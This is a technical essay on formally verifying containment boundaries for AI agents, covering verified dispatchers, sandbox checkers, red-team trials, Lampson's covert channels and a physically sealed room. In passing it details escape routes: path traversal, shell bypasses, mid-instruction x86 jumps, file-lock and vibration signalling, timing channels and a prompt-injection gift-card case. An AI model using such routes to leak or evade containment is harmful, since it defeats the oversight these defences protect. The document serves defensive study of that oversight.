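This can happen with a filter that looks sensible. Suppose the boundary blocks any message containing a particular four-digit key. A learner that has never seen the key can print the numbers from 0000 to 9999, one per message, and the reader learns the key because it is the only number missing.

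Engineers can still prove secrecy, but they need the text of the system to do so. For leaks that two runs can reveal, Clarkson and Schneider show that the requirement becomes a safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. Rushby's method instead checks single steps. Two states are equivalent if the observer can't tell them apart. Noninterference follows if each of the observer's commands gives the same output in equivalent states, every command takes equivalent states to equivalent states, and the secret group's commands leave the observer's view unchanged.

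The engineer can apply Rushby's method to the boundary, treating the key store as the secret group and the learner as the observer. The engineer can do the proof without knowing anything about the policy. With or without the key, the learner begins with the same observations, so a deterministic policy picks the same first action. That action leads to the same second observation, and so on to the end of the run, so nothing the learner prints can depend on the key.

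If the learner receives the key and controls even one yes-or-no signal that a reader can see, then $\Pi$ includes a policy that uses the signal to send the first bit of the key. Complete secrecy for every policy is then impossible, and the engineer can only limit how many bits get out. Schneider mentions that a monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property that implies secrecy. One example is a ban on all output after the learner has read the key, if the ban covers every way of sending a message.

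### Five requirements

| Requirement | Kind | What a boundary can do for every policy |
|---|---|---|
| At most three writes an hour | Safety | Keep the times of the last three writes and block another until the oldest is an hour old |
| Never leaves the fenced area | Safety | Enforce it, if the machine can't break the fence or the boundary can stop the machine in time |
| Eventually answers | Liveness | Print a default reply, but not produce a real answer |
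| Reveals nothing about the key | Hyperproperty | Keep the key from the learner |
| Never misleads the reader | No agreed specification | Limit the form or length of messages, but not ensure their honesty |

The limit on writes is the easiest to guarantee, if the clock is reliable and all writes take a single route. Guaranteeing the fence requires a model of the vehicle as well as a monitor, because a heavy vehicle keeps rolling after the order to stop.

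"Never misleads the reader" is hard to state as a safety property, even though a misleading message appears at a definite moment, because whether a message misleads depends on the facts and on what the reader already believes. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their method for a similar reason. Their proofs can refer to actions, events and the state of the system, but not to the meaning of what the AI writes. Even with a precise definition, the monitor would have to recognise a misleading message quickly enough to block it.

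### Filters that judge content

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this kind of recognition can be infeasible. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before they reach a language model and tries to reject those that would lead to harmful output. It makes these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors. The formal proof uses a design from 1996 that researchers believe to be secure, although nobody has proved it.
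- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights.
- Innocent prompts vary a great deal, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.

Under these assumptions, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter can reliably tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, the result also holds for filters with far more computing time and needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist.

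A second theorem covers filters on the model's output. These filters may run for longer than the model, but neither the filter nor the model has access to the true measure of harm. Ball and colleagues show that for every model there is a second model of similar speed, and a measure of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful by this measure and no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's.

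Both theorems prove only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that their models behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million in the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts. A guarantee for every policy has to cover these contrived models, just as it has to cover models with planted backdoors.

The second theorem is less of a problem for the engineer, because its measure of harm is also contrived and the engineer can promise a limit on length instead. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

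Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This seems too broad, because their prompt theorem applies only to filters that let innocent prompts through. It doesn't cover a filter that blocks most innocent prompts too, such as one that accepts only 50 questions an engineer wrote in advance. A choice among 50 questions carries less than six bits of information, which leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction, although a model that remembers earlier questions could piece one together over time. This filter is a short list, so it doesn't need to be as intelligent as the model and its own trustworthiness isn't in doubt, but users can't ask anything else.

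### Strictness and usefulness

The same trade-off applies to monitors. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter requirement always enforces the original one too. For instance, a ban on all messages also prevents messages after a file read. An engineer who finds a requirement hard to enforce can keep replacing it with stricter ones until the proof is easy. But each replacement may block additional harmless behaviour, and at the extreme the boundary allows nothing.

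A box that emits nothing satisfies every safety property that a halting monitor could enforce, whatever policy runs inside it, but no policy can do anything useful there. A safety claim therefore needs to be paired with a claim about usefulness, which can be much weaker. The safety claim must hold for every policy, while the usefulness claim needs only one policy that can do its job inside the boundary, so a single example proves it.

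## Proving the software boundary

An AI agent reads files and sends emails through an agent framework, which is ordinary software that passes text to a language model, interprets the reply as a request for an operation, and performs that operation. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney prove that one such framework meets a safety requirement whatever the model requests. They verify the framework in much the same way as Klein and colleagues verified seL4, and the model appears in the proof only as a source of requests.

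### An AI with no code

Moon and Varshney work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer states what each procedure must guarantee, and Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove that the code meets those guarantees. They declare the AI as a procedure that returns a value of type Action but has no code. Since no code limits which value it returns, Dafny accepts the rest of the program only if it can prove that the guarantees hold for every value of that type. Specialists call this technique *havoc* and the empty procedure an *unconstrained oracle*. The technique lets software check the condition "for every $\pi \in \Pi$", because each request is a value of type Action, whatever policy the AI has acquired.

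The boundary itself is a **labelled transition system**

$$\mathcal{T} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{E}, s^0, \rightarrow)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the boundary can be in, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions the AI can request, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of boundary events, and $s^0$ the starting state. The arrow lists the possible steps. In the step $s \xrightarrow{a/e} s'$, the AI requests action $a$ while the boundary is in state $s$, and the boundary produces event $e$ and moves to state $s'$. Every state must have at least one step for every action, so the AI can't make a request for which the model has no answer.

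A **boundary event** is what the boundary does in response to a request, such as opening a file. A refusal is also an event, but it has no outside effect. The safety requirement is a condition $\varphi(s, a, e, s')$ on each step. It can depend on the past if the state records it, as in Schneider's monitor, where a single bit shows whether a program has read a file. Because the requirement covers events, it restricts what the boundary does, not just what it logs.

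### A dispatcher with three actions

Suppose a small dispatcher accepts three actions, "read file", "call tool" and "stop". It keeps a list of the files it has read, a list of the tools it has called, and a count of its steps. An engineer wants to prove the invariant that every listed file is in the folder /work, every listed tool is approved, and the count never exceeds 100.

At the start both lists are empty and the count is 0, so the invariant holds. The engineer then checks each action:

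| Request | What the dispatcher does | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Read file $p$ | If $p$ is in /work and the count is below 100, reads the file, lists it and adds 1 to the count. Otherwise refuses | The only new entry is in /work, and a count below 100 rises to at most 100 |
| Call tool $t$ | If $t$ is approved and the count is below 100, calls the tool, lists it and adds 1 to the count. Otherwise refuses | The only new entry is an approved tool, and the count is again at most 100 |
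| Stop | Halts and refuses all later requests | The lists and the count don't change |

A refusal changes nothing, so it can't break the invariant either. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of requests in any order. The AI can choose among infinitely many paths, but the engineer only has to consider whether a path is inside the folder or outside it.

The dispatcher has to work out a file's real location before it tests whether the file is inside the workspace folder. The lemma that Moon and Varshney prove requires every recorded path to start with the folder's name. If the dispatcher only compares text, the path /work/../secrets/key passes, although the two dots lead back out of the folder. The invariant would then be true as written even while the AI read the secrets.

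Suppose the engineer adds a fourth action, "run shell command", which has the operating system execute any text the AI supplies. An accurate model of this action has to include everything a command might do, such as reading any file on the machine that the dispatcher's account can read, so the proof fails at this case. The engineer could instead model the action as a single event, "ran a command", which changes neither list. The proof then succeeds, because no command adds a forbidden entry to a list. But the AI can still read /secrets/key with one command, and the file list won't record it.

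Moon and Varshney warn that allowing a general shell reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell enforces. An approved tool that executes code, such as a Python interpreter, would weaken the guarantee here in the same way, since the dispatcher checks only the tool's name. This seriously limits the guarantee in practice, because many coding agents work mostly through a shell.

### From the model to the framework

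The dispatcher in the table is much simpler than a working framework, which also has to manage its history, errors and task order. Moon and Varshney therefore use two transition systems with the same set of actions. The abstract one, $\mathcal{T}_M$, contains only what the safety requirement needs. The concrete one, $\mathcal{T}_I$, describes how the framework operates. A relation $\mathcal{R}$ pairs abstract states with concrete states, and a relation $\mathcal{Q}$ does the same for events. For example, a concrete state with a detailed, time-stamped log would pair with the abstract state that lists the same files and tools.

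The concrete system **refines** the abstract one if it meets three conditions:

- **R1 (start).** The two starting states form a pair in $\mathcal{R}$.
- **R2 (steps).** Whenever the concrete system can take a step from a paired state, the abstract system can take a matching step with the same action:

$$s_I \xrightarrow{a/e_I} s_I' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, s_M', e_M:\; s_M \xrightarrow{a/e_M} s_M', \;\; (s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R}, \;\; (e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}$$

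- **R3 (safety).** For every such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies the abstract requirement $\varphi_M$, the concrete step satisfies the concrete requirement $\varphi_I$.

Their soundness theorem (Theorem 3.2) states that if the abstract system satisfies $\varphi_M$ at every step for every sequence of actions, and the concrete system refines the abstract one, then the concrete system satisfies $\varphi_I$ at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

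For any AI and any run of the concrete system with that AI inside, the proof constructs an abstract run with the same actions. By R1, the two systems start in paired states. If they are in paired states before a concrete step, R2 provides an abstract step with the same action, after which the states are paired again. By induction, the construction continues through the whole concrete run. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, so each step of the abstract run is safe. By R3, each step of the concrete run is safe too.

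The argument does not depend on how the AI chooses its actions, so it also covers an AI that keeps training during the run.

Under R2, the abstract system has to match everything the framework does, so the framework can't have a dangerous behaviour that the abstract system lacks. The framework doesn't have to do everything the abstract system allows, so a framework that refuses every request can also satisfy the theorem.

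### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney apply the theorem to PocketFlow, which its developer describes as a 100-line framework. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph in which each node does one job and emits an action that determines which node runs next. The proof covers the loop that moves from node to node, with an action type that has four variants. The framework may read files only under the workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take steps only while the step count is within its limit. This safety requirement closely resembles the one for the small dispatcher.

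Two Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Dafny should reject an invalid proof, but a model can still mistakenly prove the wrong statement. To guard against this, the model that writes the safety requirement doesn't see the framework's code, so it can't simply restate what the code already does. Each specification must also be well-formed, and Dafny must reject two deliberately broken versions of the proof, one with its central invariant emptied out and one with a plausible error added.

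The pipeline ran four times on two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. For comparison, the model could see the code in some runs while it wrote the safety requirement. Every specification passed the three tests, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). This took far less work than the 20 person-years spent on seL4, but PocketFlow is tiny and the theorem covers three rules instead of the program's entire behaviour.

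Dafny then compiled the verified program to Python. The researchers sent the Python version a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The theorem assumes that Dafny's compiler is correct, and this test checks that assumption but does not prove it.

One of the successful proofs was worthless because it did not restrict which documents the agent read. In the document workflow, the sensitive operation adds a document to a list called docs_read, and the framework is supposed to accept only documents that the developer has allowed. The specification template had a list for tool calls but none for documents read. The model that could see the code identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty throughout. The statement "every tool on the list is approved" was then true because the list was always empty. This specification also passed all three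 tests.

The model that couldn't see the code treated each document as a tool, which produced a clumsy but genuine check. Moon and Varshney propose also testing whether each list in the requirement can acquire an entry. That test would catch this mistake, but a human still has to judge whether the three rules are the right ones.

### Effects that bypass the proof

A language model produces text, and a parser converts that text into a request of type Action. In the abstract on the conference website, Moon and Varshney claim enforcement for every possible AI output, but their paper claims it only for every value of the action type. The difference could matter because a malformed reply that hijacked the parser would never become an action, so the theorem would not cover it. The parser is therefore part of the trusted base, along with Dafny, the written safety requirement and the relations between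 the two systems.

The largest assumption, called **effect exclusivity**, is that no effect on the outside world bypasses the verified software. Each effect must also appear in the model as a boundary event. A direct call from other Python code would break this assumption, as would a network connection that the agent's process can use by itself. The theorem also does not cover operating system bugs or hardware faults. The model does not represent timing or several processes running at once, and it describes how the framework operates rather than the Python program that finally runs.

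Checking effect exclusivity means finding every route out. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls inside an operating-system kernel and lists 59 such routes. The gateway controls 43 of them, and the paper discloses six paths for system calls (direct requests to the kernel) that the gateway does not yet control. A list that discloses such gaps is more useful to an auditor than an assurance that everything goes through the gateway, but it can't include paths that nobody thought of.

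*Containment Verification* is a workshop paper about a deliberately minimal framework. Widely used frameworks have many more kinds of action and far more complicated code, and Moon and Varshney regard an interface with dozens of variants as the real engineering test of their approach. They also recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage if something gets past the framework. Older work shows that engineers can also prove properties of a sandbox, even one that has to contain arbitrary code.

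### Checking machine code before it runs

Google built Native Client to run machine code from websites inside its Chrome browser. The code could come from anyone, so a checker examined each program before it started. An accepted program was supposed to read and write only its own data, execute only its own code, make no system calls, and communicate with the browser only through fixed entry points. A contest run by Google exposed exploitable bugs in early versions of the checker.

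*RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) presented a replacement checker for the 32-bit x86 processor, with a machine-checked proof. The processor can confine a program's reads, writes and jumps to areas of memory defined by special registers, so the checker has to make sure that the program never changes those registers.

A checker that reads an x86 program from start to finish can miss forbidden instructions, because x86 instructions vary in length and a jump can land in the middle of one. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 form a harmless instruction that loads the number 32,973 into a register. If the program jumps to the second byte, the processor instead reads CD 80, which is a system call on 32-bit Linux. A hostile program can hide forbidden instructions this way and compute the jump addresses while it runs.

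Native Client closes this route by restricting jumps. When a program jumps to an address it has calculated, the instruction just before the jump must round that address down to a multiple of 32, so a jump aimed at byte 1,003 lands on byte 992. The checker confirms that a permitted instruction begins at every 32nd byte and that no other jump can skip the rounding instruction.

Morrisett and colleagues prove that a program that passes these checks stays in the sandbox. A state is safe if the special registers and the code are unchanged and the checker approved the next instruction. From a safe state, running the next instruction leaves the program either in a safe state or one instruction away from one. The second case covers the rounding instruction and the jump that follows. By induction, the program never leaves the sandbox, whatever it computes or data it reads.

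The proved checker was also faster than Google's, taking 0.24 seconds instead of 0.90 on a program compiled from about 200,000 lines of C. An earlier verified tool for a different processor needed about 2.5 hours for a 300-instruction program. The speed matters for a learner that writes its own programs, because the boundary can check each one just before it runs.

RockSalt can't yet confine the learner itself because it doesn't support floating-point arithmetic, the calculations with fractional numbers that neural networks normally use. If it did, the engineer could check the network's code once and let training continue, because the network's weights are data and the proof holds however the data changes.

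The proof also relies on a trusted base. Morrisett and colleagues translated their checker into C by hand, in under 100 lines, and tested that version but did not prove it correct. They also built their own model of the processor. A later tool, uwplse's *SaltShaker*, compared the model's treatment of over 15,000 instruction variants with separate specifications and found seven bugs, which the RockSalt developers then fixed. The original theorem was therefore about a slightly different processor from the real one, though an error in the model doesn't necessarily let code escape the sandbox.

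In 2017 Google announced that WebAssembly, a portable code format, would replace Native Client in most of Chrome. WebAssembly doesn't allow jumps into the middle of an instruction, but a compiler has to translate it into machine code before it runs, and a compiler bug can let a program escape its sandbox. *Governed MCP* relies on such a compiler. For attackers who know of compiler bugs, it recommends a hypervisor instead, which uses processor support to run each system in its own virtual machine. A guarantee for every WebAssembly program requires proving the compiler correct or checking the machine code it produces, as RockSalt does.

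### Giving the attackers a partition

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. Under the rules described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers, known as the Red Team, had the source code and all the design documents, but no physical access to the vehicle. Everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

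At the start, the Red Team had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to a quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common memory errors. They proved that the new version discards any message that is malformed or lacks proper authentication. They also proved a liveness property: any valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually affects the motors. This doesn't cover jamming, which stops messages from arriving. The Red Team attacked the new version for another six weeks and failed to break in.

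The trial more relevant to a learner involved Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Nobody had verified its camera software, and rewriting everything was impractical, so the engineers ran such software in a Linux virtual machine on top of the seL4 kernel. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the arrangement on the quadcopter, the model for the helicopter. The virtual machine's only connection to the rest of the aircraft is a small component that checks messages cryptographically and forwards only authorised commands to the flight computer.

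This design depends on two theorems about seL4:

- **Authority confinement.** No component ever gains more access than the written access rules allow, however the system develops.
- **Integrity.** Whatever a component does, it can't modify any data that the rules don't permit it to modify.

If component A may only send messages to component B, then A can alter nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and B's record of what it is currently running. This holds for any program running in A, including a learner.

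According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the Red Team spent six weeks trying to break into the modified helicopter from outside, without success. They were then allowed to start inside the camera partition. They could not get out of it or disturb the other systems, and they failed again when the engineers repeated the test in flight with two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports a flight in February 2017 in which rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely.

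DARPA's description of the attackers as mathematically guaranteed to stay in their partition is slightly too strong. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools did not yet prove the whole system secure, and its argument depends on the cryptographic component behaving correctly. The Red Team's failure to escape is useful evidence about these unproved parts, because a mistake in them might have let the team out. But that evidence comes from a limited number of attacks by one team, whereas the integrity theorem covers all programs.

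The trials also tested a fairly narrow claim. The partition could still send image data to the ground station, and the proof does not cover the content of those images, so a learner in the same position could send the operators misleading pictures without breaking any rule. seL4's confidentiality proof also does not cover leaks through timing.

### Guards for agents in 2026

Several projects in 2026 apply similar methods to AI agents. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In one example, an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output, and the unguarded agent follows it and charges a price difference to the attacker's gift card. On the τ²-bench benchmark, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, and guarded agents made none.

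The zero is unsurprising, since the guard exists to block those calls. The agents completed about as many tasks as before when the guard's refusals included a reason, and this more informative result supports the usefulness claim.

A sequence of calls may be harmful even if each call passes its own check. *Tether* (2026) proves that no sequence of calls permitted by a set of rules, however long, can lead from a given starting state to a bad state, such as one where secret data has reached the agent. A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it. If the rules are faulty, a search may find a sequence that reaches a bad state despite them. The proof covers only the rules, so the engineer also has to establish that the software applies them to every call.

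All of these guards need a lower layer that stops the agent from tampering with them. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, assumes that its kernel is small enough to verify or audit thoroughly and that the hardware keeps programs apart. AI may make such a kernel easier to verify. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents in verifying xv6, a small kernel written for teaching.

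*Airlock* (2026) notes that agents have already escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and configuration errors, including during training at OpenAI. An agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the rules or alter the logs. *Airlock* therefore uses a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. This removes two very large programs from the part of the trusted base that guards this memory, but the protection still depends on the processor, and the guarantee for each type of processor excludes certain attacks.

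## Physical isolation and unintended channels

Whether effect exclusivity holds depends on the software, the rest of the machine, and the room the machine is in. The engineer therefore also has to look for physical channels out of the room, including unintended ones.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the service to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. If the service does the job badly, the customer gets wrong answers and can complain, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

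Lampson wants to confine "an arbitrary program" so that it cannot leak information, even if confinement stops some programs from working. This guarantee is policy-independent, and it also applies to the closed room if the learner takes the place of the service.

He lists the leaks he can think of and sorts the channels into three kinds:

| How the service leaks the data | Kind of channel |
|---|---|
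| Remembers it until the owner next calls the service | Storage |
| Writes it to a permanent or temporary file that the owner can read | Storage |
| Sends a message to a program the owner controls | Storage |
| Opens and closes a file, which changes whether the owner can open it | Storage |
| Encodes it in the bill, which the owner has to see | Legitimate |
| Varies how hard it works the computer, which changes the speed of other programs | Covert |

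The service needs only read permission to leak data by opening and closing a file. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The owner's attempt to write to the file fails if the service has it open and succeeds if the service has closed it, so the owner learns one bit from each attempt. Two more files, used the same way, signal "bit ready" and "bit received", which lets the service send any number of bits.

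The effect on other programs' speed is much fainter, because many other things also slow a computer down. Lampson points out that, with a suitable code, the service can still send its message reliably through any nonzero effect, though a fainter effect makes transmission slower.

(Lampson reserves the word "covert" for the last row of the table. On the definition used here, a covert channel is any channel that can carry information without having been designed to, so the file lock is one too.)

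Lampson's strictest remedy is total isolation, in which the service keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. Since even a request to the operating system counts as a call, few useful programs could run this way. A looser rule lets the service call other programs if they are confined or trusted not to leak.

Lampson proposes **masking** for the bill and the computer's speed. The customer decides beforehand what the bill will be and how heavily the service will appear to load the machine. The operating system then slows the service down or adds unnecessary disk reads to match, so the owner sees the same pattern whatever the service does. If this uses too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

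All of this requires a complete list of channels. Lampson thinks an operating system has a surprisingly large, though finite, number of channels, and he doubts that any rigorous method can identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity.

According to Cock, Ge, Murray and Heiser of Trustworthy Systems, a well-designed kernel can provably eliminate storage channels. This is possible because the kernel's code determines what it stores and who can read it. The researchers considered timing channels still beyond formal analysis, because timing depends on caches and other parts of the processor that the code doesn't describe.

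### A list based on physics

An engineer can also list the physical carriers of information instead of the mechanisms that might use them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, do this in an appendix, where they design the closed room in detail. They assume that information can cross space in only four ways:

- matter waves, such as sound, vibration and heat
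- packets of matter, such as a thrown object or a puff of gas
- light, which here includes radio and all other electromagnetic radiation
- gravitational waves

A new kind of microphone would still pick up matter waves, so inventing one would not add to a list of carriers. That list would need revision only if our understanding of physics changed, whereas Lampson's list could grow with every new feature of the operating system.

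The room itself is a set of nested boxes. From the inside out, the layers are:

| Layer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Glass box | Holds the operator, who can see out but can't touch the equipment |
| Near-vacuum | Carries almost no sound, and its pressure rises if the glass breaks |
| Inner concrete box | Holds the computer, the lasers and the pressure sensors |
| Second near-vacuum | Carries almost no sound, and its pressure rises if either concrete box leaks |
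| Outer concrete box with a Faraday cage | Blocks electromagnetic radiation at the relevant frequencies |

A Faraday cage is an enclosure made of conducting material. The computer sits in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can read the screen but can't take the machine apart. He types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. Blocking one particular beam ends the session, disarms the explosives, fills the gaps with air and unlocks the doors.

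If the pressure in either gap rises before the session ends, the computer's memory is erased and the explosives destroy the whole structure, with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's risk much smaller than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. They think a nation or a large company could easily afford the room.

Besides the list of carriers, the containment argument relies on two assumptions about the operator. The first is that he can't start a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes, which limits how much energy he can release. The second is that he can't control his emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

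These assumptions rule out most carriers. An object can leave the glass box only by breaking it, which sets off the explosives. The Faraday cage blocks light. Gravitational waves from a person's movements are far too weak to detect with any known material. In principle, observers outside could track the operator by the neutrinos his body blocks, but a typical person blocks about one every few years. The operator also blocks muons, another kind of particle that passes through walls, but a layer of lead on the outer box would stop those.

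The explosives themselves create a small channel, because anyone nearby can tell whether the room has exploded, and when. If the session lasts up to an hour and observers time the explosion to the nearest second, there are 3,600 possible moments, or about 12 bits. A policy that could persuade the operator to break the glass at a chosen moment could send one message of that length. When the doors open can convey a similar amount.

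### Vibration through the support

Unless the whole apparatus is in orbit, the glass box must rest on at least one solid support that crosses the near-vacuums, and solids carry sound well. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the greatest difficulty in the design.

Very slow vibrations can't carry much information within a fixed time because they hardly change, and very fast ones would take more energy than the operator has. The engineer therefore needs to deal only with the finite band of frequencies in between. The inner part of the support weakens vibrations in this band, and the outer part adds enough random noise to mask what remains.

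Suppose the strongest vibration the operator can produce reaches the outside at one hundredth of the typical size of the noise. An observer learns almost nothing from a single reading, but averaging $n$ readings shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so after 10,000 readings the noise in the average is no larger than the signal. If the band is 1,000 hertz wide, the observer can take about 2,000 independent readings a second, or 10,000 in five seconds. The operator could therefore send roughly one unreliable yes-or-no signal in that time, or about 700 an hour. If the support weakens the vibration by another factor of ten, each signal takes 100 times as long, and the operator can send only about seven an hour.

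The engineer can therefore make the total number of bits as small as desired but not zero, which is consistent with Lampson's warning about faint effects. Shannon's formula for channel capacity makes this rough estimate exact. The noise must also be unpredictable, because an observer who could reproduce it could subtract it.

The part of the support that weakens the vibration is still unfinished, and Cohen and colleagues call it an interesting engineering problem that they don't aim to solve rigorously. They suggest a sensor that detects the wave at one point and a device further along that produces an exactly opposite wave. This would cancel the sound perfectly in a one-dimensional support. A real support has thickness, so the wave varies across it, and a long, narrow section would be needed to even it out before each round of cancelling.

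The paper concludes that an engineer could build the room so that no more than $X$ bits about the operator's behaviour get out during a session, but it doesn't give a value for $X$. The builder can measure how much the support weakens vibrations by shaking the glass box harder than a person could. This would test the hardware, so further training of the learner wouldn't invalidate the result.

### What the room covers

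The argument applies to anything the operator does with his body inside the glass box. It does not depend on his loyalty or good sense, so it holds even if the learner deceives, bribes or threatens him. The $X$-bit limit on what he can send therefore holds for every policy that acts on the world through him. Few other safety measures have this property, because most rely on the people involved to behave sensibly.

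The guarantee from physical isolation applies only while the doors are shut, since the operator can take what he has read outside once they open. Cohen and colleagues address what happens after that with a rule about when the learner's reward is settled.

The computer is a more serious gap. The two assumptions about energy and particles concern the operator, and the conclusion concerns information about his behaviour. But the learner also controls a machine, which sits outside the first near-vacuum and can use far more power than a human body. Unless the computer runs on a battery, it also needs a power cable through the outer layers. Researchers have repeatedly shown that computers with no network connection can leak information through physical side effects of their operation. For the guarantee to cover every policy, the engineer therefore needs a separate limit on what the computer emits.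 The outer layers would help, but the engineer would still have to show that they enforce this limit.

The room also limits the learner's effects on the outside world differently from the outside world's effects on the learner. The limit on vibrations applies only to those going out, because someone outside could use more energy than one human body can supply, for example by hitting the support with a pile driver.

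A channel that carries information in can undermine some guarantees, though not the guarantee that nothing gets out. It could give the learner the code to a lock, for example, or carry instructions from an accomplice. It can also make an outbound channel more useful. In Lampson's file-lock example, the owner signals back after every bit, so the service can send the next one at the right time. Without that signal, the sender has to repeat bits without confirmation that they were received.

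### The circuit that picked up radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an input channel that the experimenters had not anticipated. Layzell was trying to build oscillators, circuits whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors. He wanted them to run at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates, chose how to connect the transistors through a board of programmable switches. Each candidate ran on the real board and received a score based on the strength of its output and how close it came to the target rate.

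Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, signals that were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement. The circuit board's metal tracks, which the experimenters had intended only as wiring, served as an aerial.

The scoring rule gave no credit for frequencies up to 60 hertz, so that the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply couldn't pass for an oscillator. The experimenters had considered interference from the mains, but they overlooked interference from the computers.

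Some of the other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30%. The circuits didn't oscillate in simulations that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected the hardware to have.

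The failed simulation matters for proofs because a proof also relies on a model. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can contain only the interactions its designer put in. The same is true of the model behind a proof. For example, the dispatcher's file list left out any files that a shell command read.

A list of carriers would have been more reliable than a list of components. Cohen and colleagues' list included light, which covers radio, and a suitable Faraday cage around the bench would have blocked the radio signals. The cage alone wouldn't have stopped the soldering iron's effect, which reached the circuit through the power supply. Even when an engineer has identified the right carrier, a wire that passes through a barrier can carry a signal past it.

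The experiment is weaker evidence about learners than people sometimes suggest. It shows a system receiving an outside signal but doesn't show it sending one. The algorithm could also rewire its hardware, whereas a learner on an ordinary computer can usually choose only which instructions run, on chips designed to hide their physical quirks from software. Finally, the algorithm found the radio signal because amplifying it raised the score. Trial and error is unlikely to find an outgoing channel if using it never changes the learner's reward, but the guarantee must also cover a learner that knows enough physics to infer that the channel exists.

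*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a circuit that Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip and worked only at the temperature of his laboratory. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from across modern machine learning, including systems that broke constraints their developers thought were secure. They conclude that such behaviour is common in learning systems generally. Because they chose the cases for being surprising, the collection can't be used to estimate how often a learner will find an unlisted channel. But it makes it hard to argue that a channel is safe because nobody has thought of a use for it.

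### Timing and determinism

A learner that can only print text on a screen can still choose when to print it, so answering "yes" after three seconds instead of four may convey additional information. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of a single action can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information, because a more precise clock can always distinguish more moments.

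Timing can also carry information into a program. A program that can read a clock can measure how fast it is running and infer what other programs on the machine are doing. **Deterministic execution** closes this channel by making everything the program computes depend only on its stated inputs. The program's clock counts the program's own steps, so it always shows the same time after a million instructions, however busy the machine is. The system must also fix anything else that could vary between runs, such as the order in which a large network adds up its numbers.

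Lipner discussed this requirement in 1975. According to Purdue University lecture slides summarising his paper, each program must see a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, but users also have a sense of time outside the system. Anyone in front of the screen can look at a watch. Determinism fixes the message's content, but the policy can still affect when it appears by changing how long the computation takes.

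A fixed schedule closes the outgoing timing channel. If the boundary shows one message every minute, on the minute, and a blank when the learner has nothing ready, the timing is the same for every policy. Whether a message is blank still conveys something, but that counts as part of the content. The schedule also slows the learner down, so a question it could answer in a second takes a minute. Lipner concluded that closing covert channels degrades performance unreasonably.

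### Predictive mitigation

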